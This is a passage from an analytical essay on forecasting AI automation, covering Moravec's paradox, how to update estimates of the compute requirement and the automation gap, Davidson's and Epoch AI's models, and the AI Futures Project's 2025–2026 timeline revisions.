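### Perception and movement

Work that uses the senses and the body may also belong to the hard class. Moravec's paradox, from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, is the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than logic and mathematics, although they are easier for people.

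In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) works out what this could mean for economic growth. The example assumes that replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 1e14 FLOP and replacing an hour of physical work takes 1e21 FLOP. If the world's computing capacity grows by 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92 years. Between those two points, workers keep about half of all income.

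The 7 OOM gap is an assumption based on rough estimates, and it concerns the compute for running AI, not training it, so a forecaster shouldn't use it as a value for *d*. The delay of about 80 years also depends on computing capacity growing slowly. If capacity doubled every year, the same gap would take 23 years to cross. Bara also considers tasks that no amount of compute can automate. If full automation included any such task, no amount of compute would be enough to achieve it.

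Some of this work counts as cognitive under Davidson's definition, including a plumber's second-to-second decisions. Full automation requires AI that could direct robotic hands as well as the plumber does, but not a robot whose hands are strong and precise enough to turn a wrench. Bara divides the work differently, counting perception and control as physical.

Moravec's paradox is therefore a good reason to expect that some tasks in the economy as a whole are harder in kind, but a much weaker reason to expect this of tasks in AI research or remote office work. A forecaster could first estimate the compute needed to automate those two areas, then add a separate allowance for jobs that involve handling physical objects.

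### Limits that have already fallen

Critics have named limits on AI before, and several of those limits soon had to be revised. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the projects, has risen sixteenfold. Better tools account for some of that rise, but the lack of an automatic score didn't keep AI from improving. Expectations about research have also been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

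In mathematics, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that its proof uses a completely new construction. So a general inability to have new ideas doesn't explain why AI hasn't automated the remaining tasks.

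The objection about checkable answers still applies to the proofs, because software can check line by line whether a proof is valid. But the proofs show that reaching a checkable answer can take long, original reasoning, so the class of tasks AI can learn from checkable answers is larger than short coding exercises might suggest.

METR's investigation of Anthropic provides more direct evidence. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong METR's evidence is.

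Even taken at face value, the finding fits quite well with a tenth of AI research tasks being hard in kind. In the table above, hard tasks make up only 17% of the remaining work in late 2026 and the labour uplift is far from its limit, so researchers would hardly notice the bottleneck yet. The finding is stronger evidence against a large share of tasks being hard. If half of AI research were out of AI's reach, Amdahl's law would limit the labour uplift to 2, and the better estimates for Anthropic are already 2.2 to 2.6.

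OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That may be because AI can't do this work or because the company doesn't want it to, and only the first reason would raise the compute needed for full automation.

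A hard class probably exists, but the evidence from AI research favours a *d* of about 1 OOM or less for most judgement tasks. TASTE is the main reason to allow for a much larger *d*. Physical work could also have a larger *d*, but there is too little evidence to estimate it.

### Signs to watch for

The overall automated share, the most obvious measure to track, would give a very late warning that the remaining tasks are harder in kind. On a logistic curve, the odds of automation keep rising by the same factor with every order of magnitude of compute. If AI can't do a tenth of the tasks, the odds level off at 9, a share of 90%, and by then most of the forecast automation would already have happened.

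Repeating tests of judgement on each new generation of models would give an earlier answer. If models still choose between proposals no better than chance after another 1 or 2 OOM of effective compute, while their other scores rise, there would be a strong case for a distant hard class of tasks. Ninety-two pairs of proposals are too few for this test, but about 1,000 would reduce the margin of error from 10 percentage points to 3.

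Another test is whether the penalty for hiding the score grows with newer models. Both models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested lost about half their multiplier when the score was hidden. If that fraction holds, unscored work lags scored work by a constant few months. If newer models lose three quarters of their multiplier, and later ones nine tenths, the lag is growing.

Good tests of this kind are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost more than a million dollars. A test of slow judgement would cost even more, because somebody would have to carry out the projects and wait for the results.

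Records of how AI companies' researchers spend their time, which Kwa suggested for measuring substitution, would be a much cheaper source of evidence. If all tasks lie on a single smooth curve, the time spent choosing problems and judging unclear results should shrink roughly in step with other human work. If these tasks are instead a harder tenth that needs 3 OOM more compute, they would grow from 17% of the remaining work to 24% in one year and 41% in two, while the overall share of work automated would hardly differ from the single-curve case. The records would have to separate choosing what to do from checking AI output, because checking also takes more time as AI does more.

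## Updating the requirement and the width of the gap together

When AI automates work earlier than expected, a forecaster can lower the estimated compute requirement for full automation, which slides the automation curve toward less compute. The forecaster can also stretch the curve by widening the estimated gap between partial and full automation. Either change alone attributes the whole surprise to one estimate, so a forecaster who is unsure about both should revise both.

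### One measurement, two unknowns

Let *r* be the base-10 logarithm of the full-automation requirement, *g* the automation gap in OOM, and *s* the logarithm of the effective compute at which AI reaches a 20% share. By the definition of the gap:

*r* − *g* = *s*

With Davidson's defaults, *s* is 36 − 4 = 32. If AI actually reaches 20% at 3e28 effective FLOP, *s* is 28.5, and any requirement and gap that differ by 28.5 fit this observation exactly. The table shows four such pairs and the shares they predict at higher compute if each OOM adds the same number of percentage points.

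| Requirement | Gap | Share at 1.4e29 | Share at 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e30 | 2 OOM | 46% | 100% |
| 3e32 | 4 OOM | 33% | 70% |
| 3e34 | 6 OOM | 29% | 53% |
| 3e36 | 8 OOM | 26% | 45% |

A measurement at another level of compute would help to choose between these pairs, but only if that level is far enough from the 20% point. Measuring the 20% point more precisely wouldn't help. At 1.4e29, the last three predictions differ by 7 percentage points, which is less than the error in any current estimate of the share. At 1e31, they differ by 25 percentage points.

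For AI research, 3e28 is a realistic figure for the 20% point, because the logistic curve through a share of 2.5% in late 2024 and 41% in late 2026 crosses 20% at almost exactly that level. AI has probably not reached 20% in the economy as a whole yet.

### What the missing automation rules out

The best models of late 2026 have about 1.4e29 effective FLOP, or 29.1 on the logarithmic scale, and they can't do all cognitive work, so the requirement must be higher than that. If AI reached 20% automation at 28.5, the gap must also be wider than 0.6 OOM.

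These limits exclude very little so far, and they should be slightly looser, because Davidson's test allows organisations a year to put a new model to work. But the limits tighten whenever developers train a larger model that still falls short.

While AI is below 20%, the gap must also be smaller than the remaining distance, which is the cap that Davidson used in 2023.

The whole economy probably has a share above 1% but below 20%. Since the 1% point on Davidson's curve is 1.5 gaps below the requirement, this means:

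*g* < *r* − 29.1 < 1.5 × *g*

The gap is therefore between two thirds of the remaining distance and all of it. If the requirement is 1e36, the gap is 4.6 to 6.9 orders of magnitude, which excludes Davidson's default of 4. If the requirement is 1e33, the gap is 2.6 to 3.9 orders of magnitude.

The lower limit on the gap depends on the length of the lower end of the curve, which Davidson made shorter in his software than he believed it to be. If going from 1% to 20% takes as many OOM as going from 20% to 100%, the gap only has to be more than half of the remaining distance. A requirement of 1e36 then allows a gap of 3.4 to 6.9 OOM, which includes Davidson's 4. So a small amount of automation across the economy is compatible with both his requirement and his gap if the lower end of the curve is longer than it is in his software.

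In his simulations, Davidson used the lack of automation to revise the gap but not the requirement, because Cotra's estimate of the requirement already accounted for it. Evidence that AI has automated more than expected is new, so a forecaster can use it to revise both.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Before seeing any automation, a forecaster believes that:

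- *r* has a normal distribution with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 4
- *g* has a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5

The forecaster therefore expects AI to reach 20% at 36 − 4 = 32. AI reaches it at 28.5, with a measurement error of 0.5, so the surprise is 28.5 − 32 = −3.5 OOM.

If the forecaster considers the requirement and the gap independent, each takes up a part of the surprise in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The variances are 16 for the requirement, 2.25 for the gap and 0.25 for the measurement, which add up to 18.5. The new means are:

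*r* = 36 − 3.5 × 16/18.5 = 33.0

*g* = 4 + 3.5 × 2.25/18.5 = 4.4

The estimated requirement falls by 3 OOM, and the estimated gap widens by 0.4 OOM. The requirement moves about seven times as far because the forecaster was much less sure of it to begin with. Its standard deviation also shrinks from 4 to 1.5, while that of the gap barely changes, from 1.5 to 1.4. The forecaster therefore learns a lot about the requirement from a single observation of early automation, but almost nothing about the width of the gap.

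The result changes if the forecaster already believed that high requirements go with wide gaps. Write sd for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between *r* and *g* before the observation. The general formulas are:

change in *r* = surprise × (sd(*r*)² − ρ × sd(*r*) × sd(*g*)) / *V*

change in *g* = surprise × (ρ × sd(*r*) × sd(*g*) − sd(*g*)²) / *V*

*V* = sd(*r*)² + sd(*g*)² − 2ρ × sd(*r*) × sd(*g*) + 0.5²

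With a correlation of 0.6, the product ρ × sd(*r*) × sd(*g*) is 3.6 and *V* is 11.3. The requirement falls by 3.5 × 12.4/11.3, to 32.2. The gap now narrows by 3.5 × 1.35/11.3, to 3.6.

| Correlation before | Requirement after | Gap after | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 ± 1.5 | 4.4 ± 1.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.375 | 32.6 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 0.95 |

The choice of correlation changes the requirement by only 0.8 OOM. Errors in the other inputs can matter more. For example, if current models have more effective compute than the central estimate, so that AI reached 20% at 1e30, the requirement in the independent case rises from 33.0 to 34.3, a change of 1.3 OOM.

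The result also depends on the assumed gap. A reviewer of Davidson's work argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the gap is probably wider than 4 OOM, because much of the evidence, such as the spread between language benchmarks, gives only a lower limit. The reviewer would therefore rely on the highest of these limits, whereas Davidson in effect averages them with the other evidence. If the forecaster starts from a gap of 6 OOM, the same observation gives a requirement of 34.7 and a gap of 6.2 OOM.

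### When early automation narrows the gap

In the formula for the change in *g*, the bracket is positive when ρ × sd(*r*) is greater than sd(*g*). A negative surprise then makes the gap smaller. So early automation narrows the gap only if:

ρ > sd(*g*) / sd(*r*)

In the example, the threshold is 1.5/4, or 0.375. At exactly that correlation, the gap stays at 4 OOM.

If the requirement and the width of the gap are uncorrelated, a gap 1 OOM wider doesn't change the expected requirement, so the 20% point is expected 1 OOM earlier. Early automation is then evidence for a wide gap. With a correlation of 0.6, a gap 1 OOM wider goes with a requirement that is 0.6 × 4/1.5, or 1.6 OOM, higher on average. The 20% point is then expected 0.6 OOM later, so early automation is evidence for a narrow gap.

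The threshold is also the correlation that results when the 20% point and the gap are independent. Widening the gap then raises the requirement by the same amount and doesn't change our estimate of when automation starts. This seems a more natural starting assumption than treating the requirement and the gap as independent, which implies that the first tasks are easier when the gap is wider.

Davidson's reason for a correlation fits this assumption quite well. If the hardest tasks need training with a long horizon, they need more compute, but tasks that AI can learn with a short horizon don't. The requirement and the gap then rise together, while the 20% point stays the same. On this reasoning, early automation should lower our estimate of the requirement but not of the gap.

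The forecaster's cap on the gap excludes combinations in which AI would have reached 20% by 2022. Every combination with a 20% point at 3e28 already satisfies the cap, so it gives him no reason to go above the threshold. It can't help him choose between these combinations, even though it produces a correlation in his earlier beliefs.

To justify a higher correlation, the forecaster needs a reason why the 20% point and the gap should be high or low together. One possible reason is that both depend on how much capability each OOM of compute adds. Davidson observes that a moderate requirement implies a large increase in capability per OOM. If capability rises steeply with compute, AI reaches 20% early and needs little more compute to reach 100%. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, accordingly list being close to full automation as an argument for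 a gap of 1 to 2 OOM, and being far from it as an argument for 4 to 8 OOM.

There is also a good argument that early automation is evidence for a wide gap. AI may have automated its first 20% of tasks early because those tasks happen to suit it, for instance because it can memorise a great deal or because training data is plentiful. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson compares this to the automation of farming. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them.

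Which argument is stronger depends on how the early automation came about. If one general model improves at design, law and programming together, capability is probably rising steeply. If most of the gains come from work that developers have specifically trained models to do, the comparison with farming fits better. The evidence so far is mixed. The best models have improved greatly on the visual and audio projects of the Remote Labor Index, but progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics. Leaving the gap near its old value is a reasonable compromise, but the forecaster should stay as unsure about it as before.

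The threshold is higher when the forecaster observes a lower share, because a wide gap more easily explains why a lower share came early. On Davidson's curve, the 1% point is at *r* − 1.5*g*, so the correlation has to exceed 1.5 × 0.375, or 0.56, for a surprisingly early 1% point to narrow the estimated gap. In his software, the 50% point is at about *r* − 0.57*g*, which lowers the threshold to 0.21.

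### After the update, the two go together

The correlations in the last column of the example's table matter more for forecasts than the small changes in the gap. Even a forecaster who starts with no correlation between *r* and *g* ends up with a correlation of 0.94, because the observation fixes the difference between them to within about half an OOM. The gap is therefore roughly the requirement minus 28.5, whatever the requirement turns out to be.

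For instance, if the forecaster becomes convinced that the requirement is 1e31, the expected gap falls from 4.4 OOM to about 2.7. If they become convinced that it is 1e35, the gap rises to about 6.3.

A simulation that draws the requirement and the gap separately from their revised distributions would lose this information. In about 62% of its runs, AI would reach 20% automation at a compute level more than 1 OOM from where the forecaster observed it. With the correct correlation, this happens in fewer than 5% of runs. Simulations have to draw the requirement and the gap as a pair, or draw the 20% point and the gap and add them to get the requirement.

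The link also makes plausible some combinations that used to look extreme. Davidson thought a very wide gap was likely only if full automation was very hard, partly because AI was then so far from 20%. A gap of 8 OOM puts the requirement at 1e40 if the 20% point is 1e32, but at 3e36, close to the middle of his original estimate, if the 20% point is 3e28.

Later failures to reach full automation will change both numbers. Suppose the forecaster in the independent case sees models reach 1e32 effective FLOP without being able to do everything. This rules out the lowest quarter of the revised distribution for the requirement, which raises the mean requirement from 33.0 to 33.6 and the mean gap from 4.4 to 5.0. The forecaster would also have measured new shares by then, which would be more informative than the absence of full automation alone.

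The same priors give a higher requirement for the economy as a whole, where the only observation is a share between 1% and 20%. If the requirement and the gap are independent in the prior, and the lower end of the curve is set as in Davidson's software, the mean requirement is about 1e35 and the mean gap is 4.7 OOM. With a prior correlation of 0.6, the mean requirement is slightly lower and the mean gap is 4.4 OOM. The observation lowers the requirement by about 1 OOM, much less than the 3 or 4 OOM in the example, because AI hasn't yet reached the 20% point.

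### How published forecasts link the requirement and the gap

The 2025 update of Davidson's model lowered the requirement to 2e32 but kept the gap at 4 OOM in its central scenario. In the example, fixing the gap gives a requirement of 32.5, which is a good central estimate and lies between the results for correlations of 0 and 0.6. But fixing the gap makes the requirement look about three times as certain as it is, because its uncertainty then includes only the measurement error of 0.5, compared with a total of about 1.5 when the gap is also uncertain.

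Davidson pairs requirements of 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 with gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOM when he compares forecasts. These pairs put the 20% point at 1e30, 1e32 and 1e33, so the gap is narrower when the 20% point comes earlier. If we extend the line through the two lower pairs down to a 20% point of 3e28, the requirement is about 6e30 and the gap 2.3 OOM. This is a long extrapolation from best guesses Davidson made before there was any automation to observe, but it shows how strongly he linked the requirement to the width of the gap.

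Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, links them even more directly. It asks the user for the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of the simulation and the requirement:

gap fraction = (*r* − *s*) / (*r* − starting compute)

The default fraction is 0.55, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. The simulation starts in 2025 with a run of 5e25 FLOP, and the default requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, so the distance is 10.8 OOM and the gap is 0.55 of that, or about 5.9 OOM. Epoch AI admits that the evidence for the fraction is weak. It chose the default by assuming that AI would begin to automate substantially more work after another decade of scaling, which it took to be about 5 OOM.

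If the gap is a fixed fraction of the total distance from the starting run to full automation, one observation determines both the requirement and the width of the gap. GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, so its starting run of 5e25 FLOP must first be converted to the 2022 scale. At an algorithmic gain of 3 times a year, it becomes about 1.3e27, which is 1.4 OOM below a 20% point of 3e28. If the gap is 55% of the total distance, those 1.4 OOM are the other 45%. The total is then 3.0 OOM, which puts the requirement at only 1.5e30 FLOP.

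| Assumption about the gap | Requirement if AI reaches 20% at 3e28 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 OOM, as in the 2025 update | 3e32 | 4 OOM |
| Davidson's pairs, extended | 6e30 | 2.3 OOM |
| GATE, fraction of 0.4 | 3e29 | 0.9 OOM |
| GATE, fraction of 0.55 | 1.5e30 | 1.7 OOM |
| GATE, fraction of 0.8 | 1e34 | 5.5 OOM |
| Kokotajlo's gap of 2 OOM | 3e30 | 2 OOM |

Varying the fraction across GATE's own range moves the requirement by 4.6 OOM, so the result depends mostly on the assumed fraction. The fraction also depends on when the simulation starts, which is unrelated to task difficulty. Restarting GATE with a largest run 2 OOM bigger, but the same requirement and fraction, would shrink the gap from 5.9 to 4.8 OOM. Using a fraction makes some sense while AI is far below 20% automation, because it keeps the gap smaller than the remaining distance to the requirement, but it stops making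 sense as AI approaches 20% and the true fraction approaches 1.

In GATE's optional uncertainty setting, the simulation's planner revises its beliefs as AI automates more work. The user gives the planner several possible automation curves and a probability for each. Whenever the share of tasks automated at a new level of compute contradicts a curve, the planner drops that curve and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. This is Bayesian updating in which the share is measured without error.

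But this setting doesn't show how to divide a surprise between the requirement and the gap. All of its curves are identical at first, and all except one flatten out before 100%, so the planner can learn whether automation will stall but not how much compute full automation needs. Epoch AI left out other curves that reach 100% because the first exact observation that contradicted them would rule them out. Real measurements can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so a forecaster has to treat a contradicted curve as less likely without ruling it out.

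When Davidson's model came out, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo entered much lower numbers, a requirement of 3e29 and a gap of 2 orders of magnitude. He reasoned that a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap. He also doubled the returns to software research, which he thought fitted the evidence better. With these inputs, the simulation had AI automating 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with explosive progress in mid-2028.

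The forecast dates closely match later estimates, which put the automated share of AI research at about 2.5% in late 2024 and 40% to 80% in October 2026, although the recent figures include work that people still check. The forecast compute matches less well. Kokotajlo's numbers put 20% automation at 3e27 effective FLOP, and at the 1.4e29 of today's best models his curve gives about 85%, with full automation at only twice that compute. If those models have just 1e28 effective FLOP, the bottom of the plausible range, the curve gives about 40%, which fits much better. The forecast could be more accurate about dates than compute because Davidson's default settings also assumed much slower growth in effective compute than Epoch AI has since measured.

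### What a wider gap does in Davidson's model

Davidson's software uses the gap to set the distance between 20% and 100%, and also to place every lower point on the curve. Each of those points sits a fixed multiple of the gap below the requirement: 1.2 gaps for 10%, 1.4 for 5%, and 1.5 for the point where automation begins. A critic of the model has shown that this leads to odd results.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson assumed, but doesn't change the estimate for the first 20%. The requirement goes from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from 4 OOM to 7, so the 20% point stays at 1e32. But the start of automation moves from 1e30 down to 3e28, which makes the first tasks easier even though the forecaster has learned only that the last tasks are harder. AI then reaches a 6% share about two and a half years sooner, and in the model that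 is when investors recognise AI's potential and start spending much more.

The effect can outweigh an increase in the 20% point. Starting from Kokotajlo's numbers, raising the requirement to 1e33 and the gap to 5 OOM moves the 20% point up from 3e27 to 1e28. AI then needs more compute to reach both 20% and full automation, but it still reaches 6% automation sooner.

The critic changed the code so that the lower points depend only on the 20% point. The date of the 6% share then stays the same when the last tasks become harder, and takeoff with the wider gap lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson defends the original link by arguing that if tasks are bunched closely above 20%, they are probably bunched closely below it too. That is plausible, but it's an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed that users of the model don't see.

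Whether the lower and upper parts of the curve are linked matters because the whole economy is probably still below 20%. If they are linked, the point where AI reached 1% or 5% is evidence about how far apart the remaining tasks are. If they are not, that point only helps locate the 20% point, and the gap remains as uncertain as before. A forecaster should at least try the estimate with and without the link, since the rule that the gap is at least two thirds of the remaining distance comes entirely from the link.

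The critic also disputes Davidson's claim that, for a given requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner. Whatever makes the gap wide may also slow research. For example, if AI is hard to fit into existing work, its output may also be a poorer substitute for what researchers still do themselves. When the critic widened the gap to 7 OOM, made research tasks harder to substitute for one another, and stopped the model from trading training compute for thinking time, takeoff was slower and full automation came later.

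*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* likewise calls the link between a narrow gap and late automation counterintuitive, and asks Davidson to point it out wherever it comes up. The link holds only while the requirement stays fixed. Once a forecaster has observed the 20% point, the early help from AI is the same whatever the gap, but a wider gap means a higher requirement and therefore later full automation.

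## Revising forecasts of arrival and takeoff

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published four forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026. In the first, its members expected AI to take over all coding at a leading AI company in 2029 or 2032. In the last, they all expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027. The group explained its reasons each time, so we can see how much of the change in its forecasts came from evidence about automation.

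A forecaster may move a predicted date earlier because they lower their estimate of the compute required, expect effective compute to grow faster, or pick an easier milestone. The published date depends on all three, so readers can't tell from the date alone which of them changed.

### How the AI Futures Model sets a requirement

The group's AI Futures Model simulates progress in AI research and forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder could replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace its researchers too. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

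A Superhuman AI Researcher covers too few tasks to count as full automation, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to do better than a human professional, which full automation doesn't require. Full automation should therefore come no later than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and probably after the Superhuman AI Researcher.

The December 2025 model calculates the compute needed for an Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. The user enters the current horizon, its doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model converts the doublings between the two horizons into effective compute, and another setting controls whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. It then simulates when developers will reach that level of compute, accounting for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

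Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. Eli Lifland's settings gave late 2030, but Lifland moved the median to 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would take until 2085 or later.

These dates were 3 to 5 years later than those from the group's previous model, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

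### April 2026: shorter doublings and a lower target

By April, Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

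We can estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered by extrapolating a steady trend. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, so a horizon of three years, or 6,000 hours, was 12.3 doublings away. That takes 68 months at the old pace and 49 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year saves another 6 months. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total saving of 25 months. (Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because later doublings in the full model take less time anyway.)

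A shorter doubling time lowers the estimated compute requirement. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a doubling every 5.5 months takes 0.50 OOM and a doubling every 4 months takes 0.36. This change reduces the distance to an Automated Coder from 6.1 OOM to 4.4, and the lower target reduces it further to 3.9. Effective compute was growing no faster than before, but each OOM now seemed to add more capability. A forecaster who also raised the growth rate of effective compute because of the same observation would count that observation twice.

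There is little evidence for choosing between a one-year and a three-year horizon. METR pointed out in January that none of its tasks involves interacting with a person, so it is unclear whether AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project without help or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

The group had the same worry, and in August it added two other ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift − 1. If it doubles at a steady rate, then:

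months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, an Automated Coder arrives 21 months later, in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

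| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |

The forecast date depends much less on the required uplift than it did on the required horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. Uncertainty about the current uplift is a bigger problem. METR's 2026 trial found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, while a survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4.

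The doubling time also comes from those surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but this distorts the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

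This method is closely related to Kwa's logistic curve because, under Amdahl's law, uplift − 1 equals *f*/(1 − *f*), the odds of automation. If uplift − 1 doubles at regular intervals while effective compute grows at a constant rate, the automated share follows a logistic curve in the log of effective compute. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a doubling time of 5 months gives a 1/*v* of 1.5, the steepest slope in Kwa's range. An uplift of 20 corresponds to an automated share of 95%, which would take about 1.9 OOM more effective compute than the best models of August, or roughly 5e30 effective FLOP. This estimate is for coding alone, and the requirement would be higher for AI research or the whole economy.

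In the full model, the current uplift fixes one point on the automation curve, and the doubling time fixes the curve's slope there. The curve's upper end is still an assumption, but the model can now calculate the compute needed for an Automated Coder, which the user previously had to supply by guessing about horizons.

The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, and the score has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder, then reads off the corresponding score. A guess that is ten times too high makes the forecast date about a year too late. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing capacity a company uses to serve customers, so it measures AI capability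 only indirectly.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but one person chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced those choices. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who was forecasting for the first time, gave January 2029.

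Until August, the group hadn't settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Since then, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely would therefore expect later dates.

### November 2026: research automated in 2027

The largest revision came three months later, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

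All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. The group tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures for how much of each task AI does | Late 2027 |
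| Extrapolate the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate employees' reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and two use its employees' own estimates of their uplift.

The earliest date also has a weakness of its own, because it depends on unusual simulations at the edge of the original distribution. The group ran the AI Futures Model with its old inputs and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's result, which left few. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and tests of AI's research judgement give only mixed support for that. The date moves later if the simulations must also show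 an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. The group tried to find out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Much of the November revision comes from faster progress. The extrapolation of research taste still gives 2027 even though it assumes that AI won't speed up research any further, because the recent pace is well above the historical one. This acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that full automation needs less compute than previously thought. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt distinguishes AI being further along from AI being more useful at a lower level of capability. If AI is further along, less progress remains before full automation. If it has only become useful earlier, it speeds up progress, but the last tasks may need as much compute as before.

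The forecasts changed more than a comparison of their dates shows, because the new ones are for a harder milestone. Kokotajlo's August forecast of November 2027 was for an Automated Coder. The new forecast of 2027 is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved even further. AI that replaces a company's researchers can also do its coding, so Lifland's date for an Automated Coder must have moved at least two years earlier in three months.

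| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Coder, late 2029 | Coder, 2032 | New model with less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | Coder, mid-2028 | Coder, mid-2030 | Less compute for each doubling of the horizon |
| August 2026 | Coder, November 2027 | Coder, January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Researcher, 2027 | Researcher, 2027 | Faster progress at Anthropic |

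Definitions matter more as the forecast dates get closer. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when the median forecast for powerful AI is only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple that time. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. A much weaker milestone is AI that could keep making some progress without people, however slowly. Both milestones describe AI research "without humans", but they could be years apart.

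The condition about deliberate slowdowns has had little effect so far. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. An industry-wide pause, which the group wants, would make the 2027 dates irrelevant.

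### Longer forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence and expects full automation much later, giving a median of 2040 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast with Kokotajlo. The two disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving its own algorithms by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Kokotajlo himself considers full automation of AI research only slightly more likely than not in 2027.

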